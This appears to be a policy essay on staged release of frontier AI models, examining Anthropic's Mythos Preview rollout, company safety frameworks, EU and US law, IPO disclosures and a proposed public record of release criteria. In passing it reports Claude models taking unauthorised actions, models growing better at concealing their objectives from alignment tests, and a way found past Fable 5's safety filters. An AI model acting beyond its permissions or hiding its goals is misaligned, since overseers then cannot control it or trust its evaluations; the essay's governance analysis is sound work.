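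Mosk also found no sign that the extra flaws slowed repairs. Companies fixed flaws reported through one large outside programme as quickly as before, and versions of Linux passed on fixes just as fast. These findings cover only flaws that companies had disclosed, and Anthropic's partners had found thousands more. Mosk did not observe whether users installed the patches.

Companies without access may also have benefited. Independent researchers who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. They seem to have moved to software that Mythos Preview had not searched.

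The study compares companies that had access with companies that didn't, so it cannot show what would have happened if Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to everybody on 7 April, or to nobody until June. No comparable study appears to exist of how much developers learn from limited stages. For one to be possible, developers would have to publish how many faults their first users found, how many of those their own tests had missed, and how many they fixed before giving more people access.

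## Who decides when the next stage opens, and on what grounds

Developers rarely publish what they learned from a limited stage, so outsiders usually know that the next stage has opened but not why. If it opened because new servers had arrived, a subscription tier had gone on sale or a stock listing was near, it would have opened regardless of the safety evidence. The developer can still describe the schedule as a safety measure, and nobody outside the company can check that claim.

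### The case against milestone conditions

The releases around Anthropic's stock market listing show how hard it is to tell the reasons for a release apart. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted draft listing documents. It widened Project Glasswing the next day and released Fable 5 a week after that. In November, it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches points out that "what sells this quarter arrived on schedule" despite Anthropic's delays elsewhere.

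The dates are weak evidence of a commercial motive. Anthropic released new versions of Fable 84 and 69 days apart, so a random date would have about a one in eight chance of falling within ten days after a release. But the company did have a strong reason to keep to its schedule. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so it can't easily leave a finished model unsold for three months.

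Restricting a model can also be good for business. Three days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, wrote that withholding it was an unusual choice for a company preparing to list its shares, but could pay off in the long run. Outsiders therefore can't infer a company's motive from a launch or a restriction. They could learn more if the company published what evidence it requires to open a stage, because they could compare that requirement with the results and see whether the stage should have opened.

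### Replies to the case

A shortage of servers limits harm whatever the developer's motive, but only while the shortage lasts. Suppose a fault causes one harmful incident in every 100,000 sessions, the servers can handle a million sessions a day, and the developer needs 20 days to repair the fault. If access stays at that level until the repair, there will be 200 incidents. If new servers arrive after ten days and the developer immediately admits enough users for ten million sessions a day, there will be 1,100. The shortage gives some protection, but it can end before the fault is repaired. It also does little to prevent a severe misuse that a single customer could carry out.

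Companies usually have several reasons for a release schedule, and they shouldn't have to pretend otherwise. A milestone can reasonably keep a stage closed after the safety evidence is complete, as the shortage of chips did for GPT-4.5. It is a problem only when a milestone opens a stage before that evidence is complete. A developer that publishes the date it met each condition can admit to commercial reasons without weakening its safety claim.

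Confidentiality is a better objection, since test questions and the details of successful attacks may need to stay secret. But a developer can withhold those and still publish the pass mark and the score. If even the pass mark is sensitive, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of its criteria before the first stage, as Anthropic did with its reports of unpatched flaws, and release the criteria later. Readers could then confirm that the developer had not changed the criteria after seeing the results, though they could not judge whether the criteria were any good until their release.

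Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that AI is developing too fast for the company to specify in great detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and now prefers to ask for a strong argument that the risk is contained.

That worry is reasonable for models that are years away. It applies much less to the next stage of an existing model, because the criteria need to last only a few weeks or months. Anthropic set conditions of this kind for its own staff in the summer of 2026, after Claude models had taken unauthorised actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned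 team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old job. A developer could write similar criteria for ending a limited preview.

### What the companies' frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a policy for dangerous capabilities. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 has no condition for moving a model from selected users to the public. From October 2024, an earlier version required models that needed stronger safeguards to pass intensive testing by simulated attackers before general access, but required only access controls and monitoring for release to sufficiently trusted users. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the current version does not contain that rule.

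The policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. This helps explain how Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview for its cyber abilities and still say that the policy had not required it. A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* similarly argued in the company's defense that a model can pose a specific threat without being dangerous in the way the policy is meant to address. That may be right, but the main cyber releases of 2026 still have no written rule for widening access.

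Anthropic is clearer about who decides. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and make the "ultimate determination" on any resulting deployment plans. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The board and the trust must also approve the decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

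Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each release, and must explain in it whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also publish a separate analysis when it "publicly deploys" a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but it does not define "publicly deploys".

That omission has already caused a dispute. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic probably broke its own rule in spring 2026. The company published its analysis on 7 April, the day it announced Mythos Preview, but many launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic treated the wider release that day as a public deployment, although only about 50 organisations had access. The post's author sees no principled reason why giving 40 more organisations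 access should count as public deployment when giving it to the first partners, whose products reach most of the internet, did not.

Anthropic could reply that its earliest partners were helping with research. In its risk analysis, it described Mythos Preview as a "limited-release research preview" that was not available for general access. But it also used that label after 7 April, so the label can't explain why the duty began that day. The LessWrong author suggests defining public deployment so clearly that several disinterested observers would agree on any case. The author also thinks such details matter little for catastrophic risk, except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow a checklist.

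OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, after advice from an internal safety group. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary. It also reviews a model again when its deployment conditions change significantly, for example when customers can start fine-tuning it. A large increase in customers could count as such a change, but the framework does not list it as an example.

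Google DeepMind came closest to setting a rule for opening the last stage. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a dangerous capability level could become generally available only after a corporate governance body had judged its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google did not commit to publishing the case or the decision, so outsiders could not tell when the body had met or what had persuaded it.

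| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for moving from limited to general access | None | No separate condition, but safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk before release | An adequate safety case, if the model has reached a dangerous level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | A corporate governance body |
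| Duty to publish the decision | Regular Risk Reports, and an analysis when it publicly deploys a much more capable model | Reasons for major deployments | None |

None of the three companies promises to publish a pass mark for the next stage before the current one begins.

### When a limited preview counts as a release in law

What counts as a release is also a legal question, and the answer can determine whether a developer has to publish anything before the first stage.

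The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to "placing on the market", which means a provider first making a model available on the EU market. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The definition has no minimum number of customers, so a preview for one European company could count, and free credits would not exempt it. It is less clear whether the Act covers a preview like GPT-5.6's, which was open only to partners based in the United States but let their employees abroad use the model.

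If the first stage counts as making the model available on the market, the main legal check comes before that stage. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU's code of practice. In the template, the developer completes a full risk assessment and a report on the model before making it available on the market. The model would already be on the market before general availability, so that later stage might not trigger the same duty again.

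METR's template suggests a way to close this gap. In the November 2025 version, the developer repeats the full assessment whenever a model's "affordances", the circumstances in which it operates, change materially. The August version lists the number of users as one of these, so going from 50 organisations to the general public would require a new assessment. The template also calls for lighter tests before new teams inside the company get access. It shows how a careful company might read the rules, but METR doesn't claim that it fully complies with the code, and regulators may read the rules differently. METR also quotes European Commission guidelines that call for more thorough assessment "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model", which could well include opening a stage to the public.

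California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying includes making the model "available to a third party for use", but excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Project Glasswing's partners were mostly using Mythos Preview to examine their own software, so their access looks like deployment. A company that asks its preview customers to report faults could argue that evaluation is the main purpose, even if those customers are also doing ordinary work. The law doesn't specify how to decide which of two genuine purposes is primary.

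SB 53 requires another report for a substantially modified version of a model, but giving more people access to the same version is not a modification. A developer could therefore publish a report when it releases a model to its first 20 customers and not have to publish another when it opens access to everyone else.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law more closely, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups both laws with Illinois SB 315 as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported. He says this approach makes developers disclose their safety procedures and tests, and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois may treat the same small preview differently, depending on what each state counts as deployment. Disclosure laws of this kind leave the decision to open a stage with the company.

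### Early users who are also investors, suppliers or customers

A developer often has other business with the organisations it chooses for a first stage. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were among Glasswing's launch partners, and Yeni Şafak notes that Google and Amazon are also Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's. Two customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, which says they are widely believed to be Microsoft and SpaceX.

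There were good security reasons to include these companies, since billions of people use their products. But a developer may give a large customer early access that a smaller organisation needs more, and a partner that profits from wider sales has a reason to play down a fault that would postpone them.

The conflict can also work in the opposite direction. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns investors that the big cloud companies sell AI models that compete with its own. Those companies could therefore gain from a setback at Anthropic. Amazon's researchers found the way past Fable 5's filters that led to the recall in June. Amazon had a reason to keep quiet as a shareholder and reseller, and a reason to speak up as a competitor. Neither reason makes its finding true or false, but a reader who knows about both can at least ask for a second opinion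 from someone with no stake in the result.

Anthropic's policy bars people from formally reviewing a Risk Report if they or their organisation have a financial interest in the company, but it sets no such rule for early users. Banning investors from previews would exclude some of the most important defenders, so disclosure is a better solution. A developer that cites its partners' experience as evidence could state which of them own its shares, sell it servers or resell its models.

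Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the main document for its listing, shows that those business partners mostly hold shares without voting rights, so they generally can't vote on release dates as shareholders. They can still exert influence through contracts. The policy partly addresses this by having the Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, but the public can't see whether a contract promises a partner access by a certain date.

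### What a listed company must tell its shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors can therefore defend a costly delay, but this duty does not specify when a stage should open.

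The trust adds some independence, since its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic and can generally elect a majority of the board. thezvi is not very reassured, because he reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and he thinks its members are better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, so new shareholders would find it equally hard to force or stop a launch against the founders' wishes.

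Anthropic told investors that it often relies on its own judgement of the risks when deciding whether to release a model, and that it may fail to identify capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit. The New Republic quotes a warning that some capabilities may be discovered only after deployment, so Anthropic might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense".

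*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News) reports that Anthropic acknowledged new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". A company that expects its tests to become less reliable has a stronger reason to build a wide safety margin into any test score it requires before opening the next stage.

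Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic warned it might not be able to serve its customers adequately without enough computing power. By the end of September, it had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. It has to pay for much of this capacity whether or not it has a new model to sell, so it is under pressure to use the servers once they arrive.

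US securities law generally lets a listed company keep its product schedule private, but it forbids misleading statements about anything a reasonable investor would consider important. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that investors can sue over half-truths under the main antifraud rule, but not over pure silence. If Anthropic announced that it was waiting for safety results before opening the next stage, when it was really waiting for chips, investors might have a case, since so much of its revenue depends on new models.

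Shareholders may therefore be better able to legally challenge false safety statements than the people an unsafe release would harm. This remedy is limited because the law punishes deception, not a reckless release that the company describes honestly. It also gives lawyers a reason to keep public statements vague. OpenAI planned to delay its own listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak, so the public had no comparable filing to compare with its release schedule.

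A partner that owns shares may learn about a faulty model or a postponed stage before other investors do. Trading on that information could be insider dealing. Developers should therefore record when they told each partner and the public about a change of schedule.

### A neutral board, evaluators and audits

One remedy, proposed in 2021, is a neutral staged release board. If the board approved the criteria before the first stage and then checked the results, the developer would no longer be judging its own results. The board would need to work fast. GPT-6 Astra reached paying customers within ten days of its first release, so a board that took a month to review each stage would have become the main cause of delay. Agreeing the criteria in advance would leave the board much less to do at the end.

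The hardest problem is getting rivals to join. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) draws on the group's attempt to promote a neutral international body for identifying who was behind cyberattacks. The group found that people knew what such a body should do, but rivals would not commit to it, especially if they had to share data or risk a competitive advantage. A developer that has to wait for a board while its competitors launch freely would have the same objection. This is consistent with thezvi's reading of Anthropic's listing documents, in which the company unilaterally accepts evaluators inside its offices but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

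Embedded evaluators are easier to introduce because the developer doesn't need anyone else's agreement. Besides confirming dates, they could check that the developer had not changed its criteria and report whether a stage opened before the evidence was ready. But access doesn't give them the power to keep a stage closed, and unless their contract lets them tell the public about a missed condition without the developer's permission, they are closer to advisers than to a check on the developer.

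About once a year, Anthropic hires an outside party to review whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. The review does not cover whether the results were good. Since the policy contains no procedure for moving from a limited preview to general access, an auditor could find full compliance without examining that decision. The auditors promised under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 would face the same problem unless the signatories gave them a release rule to audit.

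Anthropic's policy also provides for outside experts to review its Risk Reports and comment publicly, but requires this only when a model is capable enough to automate AI research and the report's public version omits important information. The trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers get 30 days, which is longer than the limited stages of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4, so their comments could easily arrive after general release.

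Safety cases would help most if developers wrote a new one for each stage. When a developer argues that it is safe to give a model to 50 vetted firms, it can rely on knowing who they are. For a public release, it has to rely on the filters, monitoring and the model's own behaviour. A developer that reused the first argument would have to explain why it still held without the vetting. Outsiders would need to see at least a summary of each safety case, since a company can easily convince itself with a weak argument.

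### The power to block a release

In his June essay, Amodei compared AI models to aeroplanes and argued that government should be able to block or reverse a release that fails high safety standards. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test models above a certain amount of computing power for cyber risk, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other risks. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government had authorised and inspected.

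This would solve the main problem with voluntary boards, because every large developer would face the same tests. It could also let officials favour some companies. Amodei wanted to limit the power to those four risks and protect it against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the legislative proposal that accompanied the essay, also combines a power to block or deter deployment with a warning against heavy-handed regulation.

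The Next Web dates Amodei's essay to 10 June, two days before the government used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market. Amodei had asked for a power to reverse releases, and the government already had one, but without the published standards and safeguards he wanted.

In November, Amodei called for further rules that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, Constantin reports. Scripps News notes that this goes further than the White House accord, and that he also asked for mandatory testing.

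His June outline treats deployment as a single event, but a regulator overseeing staged release would need narrower powers. If a model's filters failed, the regulator might keep the model available to vetted defenders and close it to the public. A regulator that could only allow or forbid the whole release would have to either take the model away from defenders or leave it available to everyone. The regulator should also have to state which criterion the model failed, so that the developer knows what to repair and can appeal if the finding is wrong.

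### The minimum record

Much of this depends on new laws or cooperation between rivals, but a developer could publish a basic record of each stage without waiting for either. Suppose a hosted model is available to 50 security firms, and the developer wants to open it to paying subscribers. The numbers below are invented.

| Entry | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria, published before the stage begins | Misuse below 1 in 10,000 sessions with 95% confidence, and every severe fault repaired | Whether the developer changed the standard after seeing the results |
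| Results of the stage | No misuse detected in 31,000 sessions, and 12 severe faults reported and repaired | Whether the model met the standard |
| Decider | A named executive, with any financial interest in the launch and any formal objection from safety staff | Who answers for the decision |
| Dates | Criteria met on 20 April, servers ready on 1 May, stage opened on 1 May | Which condition determined the opening date |
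| Grounds for reversal | Access returns to the 50 firms if misuse exceeds 1 in 5,000 sessions or a universal jailbreak remains open for 24 hours | Whether the developer should have pulled back |

If a criterion turned out to be badly designed, the developer could still change it by publishing the old version, the new one and the reason for the change, preferably before it knew the results. It could also open a stage without meeting the criteria, for example to help defenders during an attack, as long as the named executive recorded the exception.

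An outsider can use the record to check whether the developer followed its own rules, but needs other evidence to know whether the figures in it are true. An embedded evaluator or auditor could confirm them. The developer should also state how it looked for misuse, since a company that barely monitors its customers will detect very little.

The need to keep some details secret doesn't have to prevent any of this. Anthropic already discloses each redaction in its Risk Reports and tries to explain it briefly. A developer could likewise withhold the method of an attack but still report that it happened, how serious it was and whether the fault has been fixed.

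A developer releasing open weights would have to write in the last row that the release cannot be reversed, and fill in the rows for criteria and results before publishing the files.
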